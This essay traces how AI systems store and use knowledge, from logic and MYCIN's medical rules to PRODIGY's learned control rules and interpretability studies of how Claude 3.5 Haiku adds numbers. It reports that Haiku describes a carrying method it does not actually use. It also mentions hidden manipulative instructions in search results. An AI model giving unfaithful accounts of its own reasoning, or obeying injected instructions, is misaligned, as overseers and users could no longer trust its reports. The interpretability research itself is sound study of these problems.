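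Moore also had a positive argument for logic. Suppose blocks A, B and C stand in a row. A is green, C is blue, and B's colour is unknown. At least one green block must be next to a block that isn't green, because if B is green, it is next to C, and if it isn't, A is next to B. To see this, a reasoner has to consider both cases without knowing which is true. Moore knew of no AI system outside formal logic that could do this. He thought doctors reason this way when they prescribe a treatment that suits either of two possible diseases.

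This is an argument for full first-order logic, which Prolog had given up. QA3 could work with "Smith or Jones is at work", but a Horn clause cannot have "or" in its conclusion. If a Prolog programmer uses negation as failure for Moore's puzzle, the program finds no record that B is green, concludes that it isn't, and returns A and B as the pair. Such a pair does exist, but if B is green, the program has named the wrong one.

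Moore's diagnosis of the early provers is convincing, but his remedy has a drawback. If the right choice among equivalent axioms depends on how a program will search, a person who knows only the subject can check that an axiom is true but not that it is a good one to use. Moore suggested putting advice about search into the axioms, as PLANNER had done, or letting the system reason about its own strategy. He credited Hayes's 1973 paper with the first detailed proposal for rules about rules.

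### McDermott's objection

In 1978, Hayes called for an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic, so that researchers could study it "free from the confines of computer programs". Drew McDermott, who had co-designed Conniver and later came to support logic, gave up on this programme in *A critique of pure reason* (1987). He argued that much useful inference isn't deduction. If so, what a system will conclude from a set of statements depends on the program that uses them as well as on what follows logically from them.

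Kowalski had used fault-finding as an example of control. If one cause of a symptom has been more common than another, a programmer can advise the system to try the rule about the common cause first. A program might have two rules: a car won't start if its battery is flat, and a car won't start if its tank is empty. The program can deduce the symptom from either cause, but a mechanic has to reason from the symptom to the cause, and neither rule implies that a car that won't start has a flat battery. If the program reports the first cause it can't rule out, the advice to try the battery rule first determines which diagnosis it gives, as well as how quickly. A person could check that both rules are correct and still not know which diagnosis the program would give.

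A defender of logic can reply that the frequencies are facts too. If the program states how often each fault occurs, it can deduce which is most likely, and a person can check the figures against the garage's records. This deals with the choice between two known causes, but it doesn't determine how long the program should look for others or how likely a fault must be before the mechanic replaces a part.

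The journal *Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's paper with replies from other researchers. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him that most reasoning isn't deductive. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he hadn't gone far enough and compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, teased him as a disillusioned convert but allowed that he was too reasonable to have turned against logic completely.

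Kowalski thought McDermott's criticism applied mainly to Hayes's plan to keep the logic fixed and vary only the control. Logic programmers were already willing to rewrite their statements to suit how a machine would use them. He also noted that McDermott's ideal was still a notation with both a logical and a procedural meaning. This is a fair defence of Prolog as a programming language, but it gives up much of what Hayes had wanted, since the programmer has to think about the machine while writing down the facts.

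## MYCIN, NEOMYCIN and PRODIGY: writing strategy down as rules

Prolog programmers guided the search by arranging their rules, so much of their search strategy was implicit in the order of the text. Hayes had proposed stating the strategy openly, in a second set of rules about how to use the first. Researchers tried this in several working programs in the 1970s and 1980s. At Stanford University, the idea grew out of work on expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist in a narrow field.

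MYCIN, the Stanford group's best-known expert system, advised physicians on infections. It worked out which organisms might be making a patient ill and which drugs to prescribe, often before the laboratory had identified any organism. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules, which it could print in English.

### A rule and its explanations

Here is one of MYCIN's rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, slightly shortened:

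```
RULE 543
IF    1) the infection is meningitis
      2) there is only circumstantial evidence
      3) the infection is bacterial
      4) the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli (.4)
      or Klebsiella pneumoniae (.2)
```

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion. A factor of 1 means the conclusion is definite. The second condition means nobody has yet observed the organism directly in the laboratory.

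MYCIN used its rules by backward chaining, working from a goal to the facts it needed, as Prolog does. In one consultation, the chain went like this:

1. To find out which organisms are causing the infection, MYCIN tries Rule 543. The first three conditions hold, so it needs to know whether the patient is receiving corticosteroids.
2. By Rule 395, a patient whose immune system is not suppressed has not received corticosteroids.
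3. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, does not have a suppressed immune system.
4. MYCIN asks the physician whether the patient is a compromised host.

The physician answered no, so MYCIN could conclude that the patient was not immunosuppressed and had not received corticosteroids. Rule 543 therefore did not apply.

Before answering MYCIN's question, the physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed Rule 343 and a message that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced Rule 395, and a third produced Rule 543, along with the conditions MYCIN had already established. After the consultation, the physician could ask how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, and MYCIN would cite Rule 395 and the question that had led to it.

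SHRDLU had explained its actions similarly, by moving up and down a list of goals. MYCIN also printed the rule behind each step, so a physician who disagreed could identify the rule at fault. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues gave a practical reason for providing explanations: both experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program that can explain what it does.

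### How good was the advice?

An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew they were rating a computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided this problem with a blinded study of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, fungal, tuberculous and bacterial meningitis.

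MYCIN and eight people at Stanford recommended treatment for ten patients from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

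| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
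| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, and the faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. But MYCIN was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The study also used only ten cases, because each evaluator had to study every case and rate 100 prescriptions.

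Much of the shortfall in MYCIN's 65% rating reflects disagreement among the evaluators. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, for example, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. MYCIN covered the organism in every treatable case without prescribing many drugs at once. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

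This is much stronger evidence of competence than the SHRDLU dialogue or QA3's test questions. MYCIN did as well as specialists on hard cases that its designers had not chosen, using rules that a physician could read. But the evaluators saw only the prescriptions, and nobody in the study tested whether people could learn anything useful from the rules.

### Why is the rule correct?

William Clancey tested that when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Soon after joining the project in January 1975, he became puzzled by a short rule that forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

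MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A reader who doesn't know this has little basis for judging the age limit, which Clancey gave as eight in his main paper on the subject and as seven in his recollections.

That paper was "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System" (1983). *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of it, describes how Clancey built GUIDON, a teaching program that used MYCIN's rules. He had assumed that rules from human experts would make sense to students. But he found that GUIDON could print a rule but not justify it, because the steps connecting the rule's conditions to its conclusion were missing.

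Physicians did not necessarily have these steps in mind either. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or explained them slowly and tentatively. Some explanations were useful but untrue. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, although biological research had discredited this account.

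The certainty factors also made item checking harder. Clancey found that the factors in rules such as Rule 543 usually mixed probability with a judgement about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A rare organism could therefore have a high factor if missing it would be dangerous. A physician couldn't check Rule 543's 0.4 for E. coli just by looking up how often the organism causes meningitis in patients on steroids in hospital records, because the rule doesn't show how much of the number comes from each consideration.

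Clancey wrote a program that supplied some of the missing reasons. It related the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program's explanation for a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholic patients may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms to the lungs, and are more susceptible to infection.

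Clancey decided against building these causal steps into the rules because a physician usually cannot confirm each step, and often infers how an organism entered the body only after making the diagnosis. A program that worked through the whole process for every patient would be inefficient. He concluded that the program should keep the causal account alongside the diagnostic rules, even though the two partly duplicate each other.

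The omission could also affect competence. A physician who knows why children shouldn't take tetracycline can decide to prescribe it anyway if the infection is likely to kill the patient. Clancey also described an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, of a kind that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN's rules didn't include that knowledge.

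### An alcoholic child

Clancey's second discovery was that the rules contained a strategy that nobody had written down. His clearest example is in this rule:

```
RULE 535
IF    1) the infection is meningitis
      2) there is only circumstantial evidence
      3) the infection is bacterial
      4) the patient is over 17
      5) the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  the cause may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (.3)
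      or E. coli (.2)
```

MYCIN checks the conditions in order and stops when one fails. If the patient is six, the fourth condition fails, so MYCIN doesn't ask whether the patient is an alcoholic. Swapping the last two conditions would not change the rule's logic or its conclusions about any patient, but MYCIN would then ask the physician whether a six-year-old is an alcoholic, unless it already had the answer.

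The rule checks the patient's age first so that MYCIN won't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. This order depends on the fact that children are rarely alcoholics, which the rule does not state. A physician who reads the rule might reasonably take the age limit for a medical criterion and wonder why alcoholism would matter less in a patient of 16. The age condition also makes MYCIN ignore the rule for a 16-year-old who is an alcoholic. To judge whether the condition belongs there, a reader has to know why its author included it.

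An alternative is to write a separate rule that a patient who is not an adult is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN had some rules of this kind, such as one that let it conclude that a patient who had never had surgery had not had heart surgery. Rule writers would then not have to remember to put an age condition first in every rule that mentions alcoholism. The word "probably" would also allow for the unusual 16-year-old who is an alcoholic.

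Looking back in 1993, Clancey questioned how much the separate rule would make explicit, since MYCIN didn't understand alcoholism with or without it. That is a fair point about the program's understanding, but the separate rule is still easier to inspect. A person can check it against what they know about children, correct it in one place, and see that it has nothing to do with meningitis.

The first three conditions of both rules also control the order of work. Because the condition about meningitis comes before the one about bacterial infection, MYCIN addresses the general question before the specific one. Clancey had to draw a diagram of which rules call on which others to find the overall order. MYCIN first determines whether there is an infection, then what kind it is, and eventually which bacteria the treatment should cover. This is a sensible way to make a diagnosis.

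The order of the rules themselves had no such purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered them. It would therefore try rule 535, about alcoholism, before rule 543, about steroids. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions and alcoholism, which were evidence for different organisms, and a student would have found no reasoning behind the sequence.

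A reader also had to know about an exception to the numerical order. Rule 86 applies when MYCIN doesn't yet know whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen, and its conclusion is about that same question. The rule works because MYCIN postpones rules whose conditions mention what they conclude until it has tried the others. Clancey restated the strategy behind Rule 86 in general terms: if you have observed nothing, consider possibilities that would produce nothing to observe.

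These examples show that a rule can look modular even though its effects depend on the rules around it. Still, Clancey did not think MYCIN's designers were wrong to choose such simple rules. The uniform format made knowledge easy to add, and the designers could build and test the program quickly at a time when little was known about expert systems.

### Rules about rules

MYCIN could also use meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Randall Davis, who had built its explanation facility, developed them to decide which rules to try and in what order. Meta-Rule 002, for example, applies to an abscess in the pelvis. If some available rules mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, and others mention gram-positive rods, there is some evidence (0.4) that MYCIN should try the Enterobacteriaceae rules first.

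A PLANNER programmer could put this kind of advice in a recommendation list, but the meta-rule identifies rules by their content instead of by name, so it automatically covers any new rule about Enterobacteriaceae. This avoids the problem in the sturdiness test, where a program ignored a new theorem because an existing recommendation didn't mention it.

Clancey thought Meta-Rule 002 still left out the part most worth teaching. It combines two separate pieces of knowledge:

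- Enterobacteriaceae are more likely than gram-positive rods to cause pelvic infections.
- A physician should consider common causes before uncommon ones.

The first is a medical fact, and the second is a general strategy. Suppose a program covers 20 kinds of infection and has a meta-rule like 002 for each. To make it consider the most dangerous causes first, its designers would have to revise all 20 meta-rules. If the strategy were stored separately from the facts, they could change it in one place without changing the facts about common causes, though they might need to add information about how dangerous each cause is.

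Clancey and his colleagues separated them in NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN that they were already designing in 1979. Its meta-rules belong to tasks, such as grouping and refining the current hypotheses, and most of them do not mention any particular disease. One meta-rule for the task of pursuing a hypothesis is:

- "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them."

When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up its unusual causes in a classification of diseases and organisms, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and Listeria, and adds them to its list of hypotheses. It then investigates them one at a time. A low white blood cell count would be relevant to gram-negative rods, but NEOMYCIN first asks a broader question, whether the patient is a compromised host. Physicians do this too, because a negative answer makes several narrower questions unnecessary.

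This organisation allowed the program to explain more. MYCIN could report which rule a question served, but not why that question came before another. NEOMYCIN could use its meta-rules to explain that it had finished with the common causes of bacterial meningitis and was now considering the unusual ones. A student can use the same strategy on a different disease. Clancey later described using such a procedure rather like a grammar, to work out what strategy might lie behind a student's or an expert's questions.

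The drawback he documented was mainly the human effort required, since he did not report running times. Reorganising the rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, because nobody had recorded the purpose of each condition. He also warned that the new approach could require medical experts to classify their own knowledge, and that they might need a lot of help to do so.

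Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy remained implicit. The order of one set of meta-rules made the program consider alternatives at the same level of its classification before more specific ones, but no rule stated that preference. The designers ordered some other meta-rules arbitrarily because they had no theory of which should come first. They could have added rules for ordering those rules, but then they would have had to order the new rules too, which is a practical version of the regress in the fable about Achilles and the Tortoise.

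Numerical priorities can also hide a strategy. Mark Stefik's MOLGEN, a program that planned genetics experiments, was meant to look for differences first, then sketch an abstract plan, then fill in the details. Stefik set this order by giving each type of task a numerical priority. Clancey pointed out that if someone asked why the program had done one task before another, an explanation facility could report only that the first had a higher priority.

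### PRODIGY learns its own advice

NEOMYCIN's designers had to extract its strategy from experts and old rules. PRODIGY, a general problem solver developed at Carnegie Mellon University, could learn control rules from problems it had worked on. Steven Minton described its learning methods in *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (1988).

Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, explains that PRODIGY made four kinds of decision: which point in the search to continue from, which goal to work on, which action to use, and which objects to use it on. A control rule could select an option, reject one, or prefer one to another. Without control rules, PRODIGY searched depth-first.

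Suppose a robot has three blocks on a table and has to put A on B and B on C. If it begins by putting A on B, it then has to take A off again, because it can't pick up B with another block on top. A useful rule to learn from this would be:

- If the goals are to put x on y and y on z, and neither is yet done, prefer to put y on z first.

PRODIGY learned such rules by explaining why a choice had succeeded, failed or interfered with another goal. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, by Minton and Carbonell, describes how it used a declarative theory of both the subject, such as what it takes to pick up a block, and the problem solver itself. It then generalised the example, keeping only what the explanation depended on. In the tower example, PRODIGY would drop the lower block's name, B, and its colour, red, because the explanation doesn't depend on them.

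This method gives better grounds for trust than finding a pattern in many examples. The explanation is a proof, so the resulting rule is correct if the theory is correct. But someone has to supply a complete and correct theory, which is feasible for blocks but much harder for medicine. PRODIGY also could not learn anything that its theory did not already imply, so its control rules only made existing knowledge quicker to use.

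### When a correct rule slows the program down

Even a correct control rule can make a program slower, because the program has to spend time checking whether the rule applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, put the condition for useful control knowledge in terms of totals: all the benefits of using it must outweigh all the costs of testing whether it applies. Minton gave each rule a utility:

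**utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching**

The average saving is the search time a rule saves when it applies, and the frequency is how often it applies when the program checks it. The cost of matching is the time that each check takes. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, but it applies in only 2% of checks, each of which takes 10 milliseconds:

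(200 × 0.02) − 10 = 4 − 10 = −6 milliseconds

If the program checks the rule 1,000 times while solving a problem, the rule makes it six seconds slower, even though its advice is always right. If the rule applied in 10% of checks instead, its utility would be +10 milliseconds, and it would save ten seconds.

Matching may be slow because a rule can mention several objects without naming them. To find three blocks that satisfy a rule's conditions, a program with 20 blocks may have to consider 6,840 ordered combinations (20 × 19 × 18). It can usually rule out many of these early, but a few complicated rules may still take more time to match than they save. A large number of rules that are each quick to match can have the same effect. This is the utility problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* cites Minton's work for the finding that solving problems can take longer after learning than before.

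PRODIGY dealt with the utility problem in two ways. It first rewrote each new rule in a simpler form that was faster to check. In the example, cutting the time per check from 10 milliseconds to 3 would raise the rule's utility from −6 to +1. PRODIGY then monitored the rule while solving more problems and discarded it if it took more time than it was estimated to save. According to Zito-Wolf, the program typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

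### What PRODIGY gained

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in three areas: stacking blocks, moving a robot among rooms and objects, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The program learned rules from one set of problems, discarded those of low utility in a second phase, and then attempted increasingly complex test problems. The learned rules consistently made PRODIGY two to three times faster, close to the improvement from handwritten rules. Minton also examined the effects of simplifying rules and discarding low-utility ones, and Zito-Wolf reports that both were critical to this performance.

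PRODIGY ran nearly as fast with the readable rules it had learned as with hand-written advice, which is encouraging for inspection. But all three areas were small and artificial. In principle, good advice should help more as problems get larger, because it reduces the number of options at every step. Zito-Wolf noted that the results did not clearly show this, which makes it hard to predict how much PRODIGY would gain on larger problems. Its training problems were also arranged to get gradually harder, because the learning was sensitive to which problems it saw and in what order.

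Most of the useful rules came from failures and conflicts between goals rather than from successes. Zito-Wolf mentions that Oren Etzioni later attributed this to the explanations of success in these areas, which tended to be recursive (they referred back to the same kind of explanation) and so were hard to turn into effective rules. If Etzioni is right, the result may not hold in other areas.

PRODIGY's rules are readable, and someone who trusts the theory behind them can check that each one is correct. Checking that a rule is worth having is much harder, because its utility depends on the mix of problems, as the change from 2% to 10% in the example shows, and on the other rules. Suppose either of two rules can prevent the same fruitless search, saving an average of 20 milliseconds per check, and each takes 12 milliseconds to match. Either rule alone gives a net saving of 8 milliseconds,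 but checking both takes 24 milliseconds and still saves only 20.

This was one motive for a later system that measured each rule's contribution to a particular planner, including the rules already in it. *COMPOSER* criticises the shortcuts PRODIGY used to estimate utility, such as learning some properties of the whole range of problems from a single example. Zito-Wolf found that when ineffective rules were present, PRODIGY could also give desirable rules too little credit for the time they saved. Someone reading the surviving rules would therefore know they were correct, but might not be able to tell why PRODIGY had kept them and discarded others that were equally correct.

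### The cost of spelling out conditions

Clancey recognised a similar run-time burden in NEOMYCIN. One of its meta-rules was to generalise questions, for example by asking about surgery before asking about neurosurgery. A designer might want to specify when to do this, perhaps when the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. That would make the rule easier to understand and check, but the program would then need to know how rare each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry, and to check both before using the rule. It would also stop generalising questions in situations the designer hadn't thought of, even if doing so would have helped.

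A programmer can avoid some of this checking by building the advice into the program. MYCIN's age condition is quick to check, and it prevents a silly question without any separate reasoning about children and alcohol, but the next person who edits the rule has to work out why the patient must be over 17.

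## Addition in language models: the method used and the method reported

Clancey's physicians often could not justify rules they followed correctly. One explanation is that much expert knowledge doesn't consist of rules, even if experts can produce rules when asked. Smolensky (1988) developed such a theory in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Connectionism is the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units.

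Smolensky distinguished two processors. The conscious rule interpreter follows instructions that people can put into words, such as laws or a method taught in a physics class. Many people can read this knowledge and check whether a conclusion follows from it, and a beginner can use it. The intuitive processor handles perception, fluent speech and practised skill. Its knowledge lies in the weights of a network, and a concept such as coffee is a pattern of activity over many units. Smolensky thought that a complete and exact description of this processor in everyday concepts would generally be impractical.

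He proposed that one network could do both jobs. A network that had learned a language could store a rule as a pattern of activity, recall it when its condition held, and carry it out. With practice, the weights would adjust until the network could do the task directly, before it could recall the rule.

Knowledge in the weights depends heavily on its context. A young child may say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed" after learning many regular verbs. On Smolensky's account, the connections that produced "went" worked well when the child knew only a few verbs, mostly irregular, but later had to compete with strong new connections that add "-ed". The knowledge is not modular, because learning other verbs damaged what the child knew about "go". McCarthy, a commentator on Smolensky's paper, complained in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that connectionism did nothing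 about a lack of elaboration tolerance, his term for the ability to take in new facts without reworking the old ones.

### The coffee objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, objected that thoughts have parts, which connectionist networks do not account for. In a symbolic system, "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee" contain the same symbol for coffee, so a rule about coffee applies to both. What in a network's pattern of activity corresponds to that symbol?

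Smolensky answered with a procedure that Pylyshyn himself had suggested in a debate. It subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, which together represent coffee in a cup. Starting from a can instead would give a somewhat different pattern, without the porcelain. Smolensky argued that these patterns have enough in common to perform most of the functions of a single symbol. He compared symbolic rules to Newton's physics, which is a good approximation within limits that a more exact theory explains.

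His answer shows how a network can have something like parts, but it makes it harder to check individual items. Someone who has identified the pattern for coffee in a cup can't assume that the same pattern will appear, or have the same effects, when the coffee is in a can.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing down any working. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that it works on the problem in at least two ways at once:

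- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- Another path finds the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrives at a sum ending in 5.

Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95. A simplified version of the last step shows why Haiku doesn't need to carry. Suppose it picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. With an estimate of 92, that is 95 rather than 85. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, since an estimate of 89 would give 85. In Haiku's actual last step, each path instead adds support to a range of possible answers.

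When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same components as before, with no sign that Haiku had used the method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while the method it uses developed as training gradually adjusted its weights. This resembles Smolensky's two processors, except that he expected people to practise with a stated rule until they could rely on intuition. Haiku could have learned its own method without ever using the school one.

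Haiku can still use the school method if a user asks for the working before the answer. It can write out each step and use what it has written, somewhat like Smolensky's rule interpreter. However, written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

### Tracing the paths

The method a language model uses is hard to find by looking at its individual units, or neurons, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem.

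They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of Haiku that process information at each word, but not the attention layers, which move information from one word to another. The transcoder has 30 million units, called features. A penalty during training kept nearly all of them inactive, so that on average about 235 were active at each word or part of a word. A person can often label a feature by finding what the passages that activate it have in common.

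The researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 addition problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as a regular grid. Within these 10,000 problems, the plot completely describes when the feature responds.

The next step was to measure how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. The influence of one feature on another is:

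**influence = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection**

If one feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a second feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 1 to the second feature's input. The second feature becomes active if its total input exceeds a threshold. The researchers draw these influences as an attribution graph, which can contain millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program then removes the less important features and connections. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many features and other points, and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

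Some of the features work like entries in an addition table, such as the one for a 6 and a 9. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the table. Suppose one feature could detect directly that two digits add up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Its input is the sum of a contribution from each digit. The two right pairs therefore produce the same total input as the two wrong pairs, because both sets have 1 and 2 in first place and 3 and 4 in second place. If the input from both right pairs exceeds the feature's threshold, the input from at least one wrong pair must exceed it too. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs of last digits provide one.

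### Changing the computation

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, and the imitation may reach the same answer in a different way. The researchers therefore intervened in Haiku itself. They reversed the effect of a group of features while the model was adding 36 and 59, and observed what happened to the other features and the answer.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path stopped working and Haiku answered 98, which is what the path would give if it added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers caution against reading much into such numbers. Suppressing the table entry for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

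The answer 98 doesn't by itself show that Haiku isn't carrying, since a person who misread 36 as 39 would also carry a 1 and get 98. The behaviour of the other features is better evidence that it isn't. In the school method, the tens digit of the answer depends on the sum of the last digits, but Haiku's estimate of a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact when the researchers disabled the last-digit path. Disabling the size estimates likewise didn't affect the last-digit path.

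The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a list of academic references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes started at minute 6 and ended at minute 45.

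Haiku's table entry therefore has some of the flexibility that Nilsson saw in declarative sentences, although it is a set of weights. A few lines of ordinary code could add by carrying, without errors, and any programmer could check them. Unlike that code, Haiku can detect that a journal reference calls for addition and find the two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues left how it does this to future work, so their tracing explains the arithmetic better than it explains the control knowledge that applies it.

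### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even in these they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Addition is probably one of the easier cases to study, because a researcher can list every problem and knows the right answer to each.

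The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. For Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect match. The graphs show the missing part as "error nodes", which affect the answer but which nobody can interpret. In a separate test on a smaller model, the researchers replaced all of the relevant layers with the transcoder's version. The altered model and the original agreed on the most likely next word in half of the cases, excluding words the original had predicted with very high confidence.

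The graphs leave a larger gap in explaining attention. The researchers recorded where Haiku's attention layers moved information on each prompt and treated this as fixed. The graphs can therefore show that information about the 6 reached the equals sign, but not why the attention layers moved it there. The researchers also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so those experiments don't show how attention would have changed in response.

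The graphs predict some effects well. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model. But when the researchers made the same change in the imitation and in the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later and became less similar over the following layers. So a graph is better evidence for a short chain of steps than for a long one.

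### Heuristics or trigonometry

Two other studies describe addition in language models differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), examined individual neurons and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond to answers in a certain range and another to answers with a certain last digit. Neither neuron can identify the right answer alone, but the right answer gets support from the most neurons.

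Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), began with how models represent numbers. They found patterns that track a number's size and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A repeating pattern works like a clock face. On a clock with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees:

- 6 is at 216 degrees.
- 9 is at 324 degrees.
- The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position of 5.

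A network can add angles by combining their sines and cosines, as in the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A clock with 100 positions gives the last two digits of the sum in the same way, and the representation of size can distinguish 95 from 195.

These accounts largely describe the same computation at different levels. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 contributes to the answer as a heuristic, while the representation behind it is a position on a clock. In a later paper, Ameisen and colleagues found features that matched many of Nikankin's heuristics and some that resembled Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. They regarded the trigonometric account as complementary to their own.

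Some disagreement remains. Several important features in the traced graphs respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which repeating waves do not describe well. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patterns preserved much but not all of the models' performance. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their division into features may not be the simplest, and that some of their less important features may be by-products of the repeating patterns. They found almost no features that represented the complete answer before the last few layers, which supports Nikankin's view that no single procedure produces it.

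If a model added using only a few clocks, a person could inspect its method by checking one formula that applies to every sum. Heuristics leave far more to check. Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features with a prominent role in two-digit addition in their smaller model.

### What a model can put into words

Haiku's mistaken account of its own method raises the question of which internal processes a language model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in later Claude models. They developed the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect what it says next or later. For each layer, they calculated:

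**J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)**

Activity here is a long list of numbers, so J is a table with an entry for each pair of numbers. The researchers averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. They could then multiply the activity at any point by J and convert the result into a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. The averaging matters because a pattern might affect word choice in one sentence even if the model couldn't talk about it elsewhere.

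Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model just counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or hidden instructions in search results that were meant to manipulate it.

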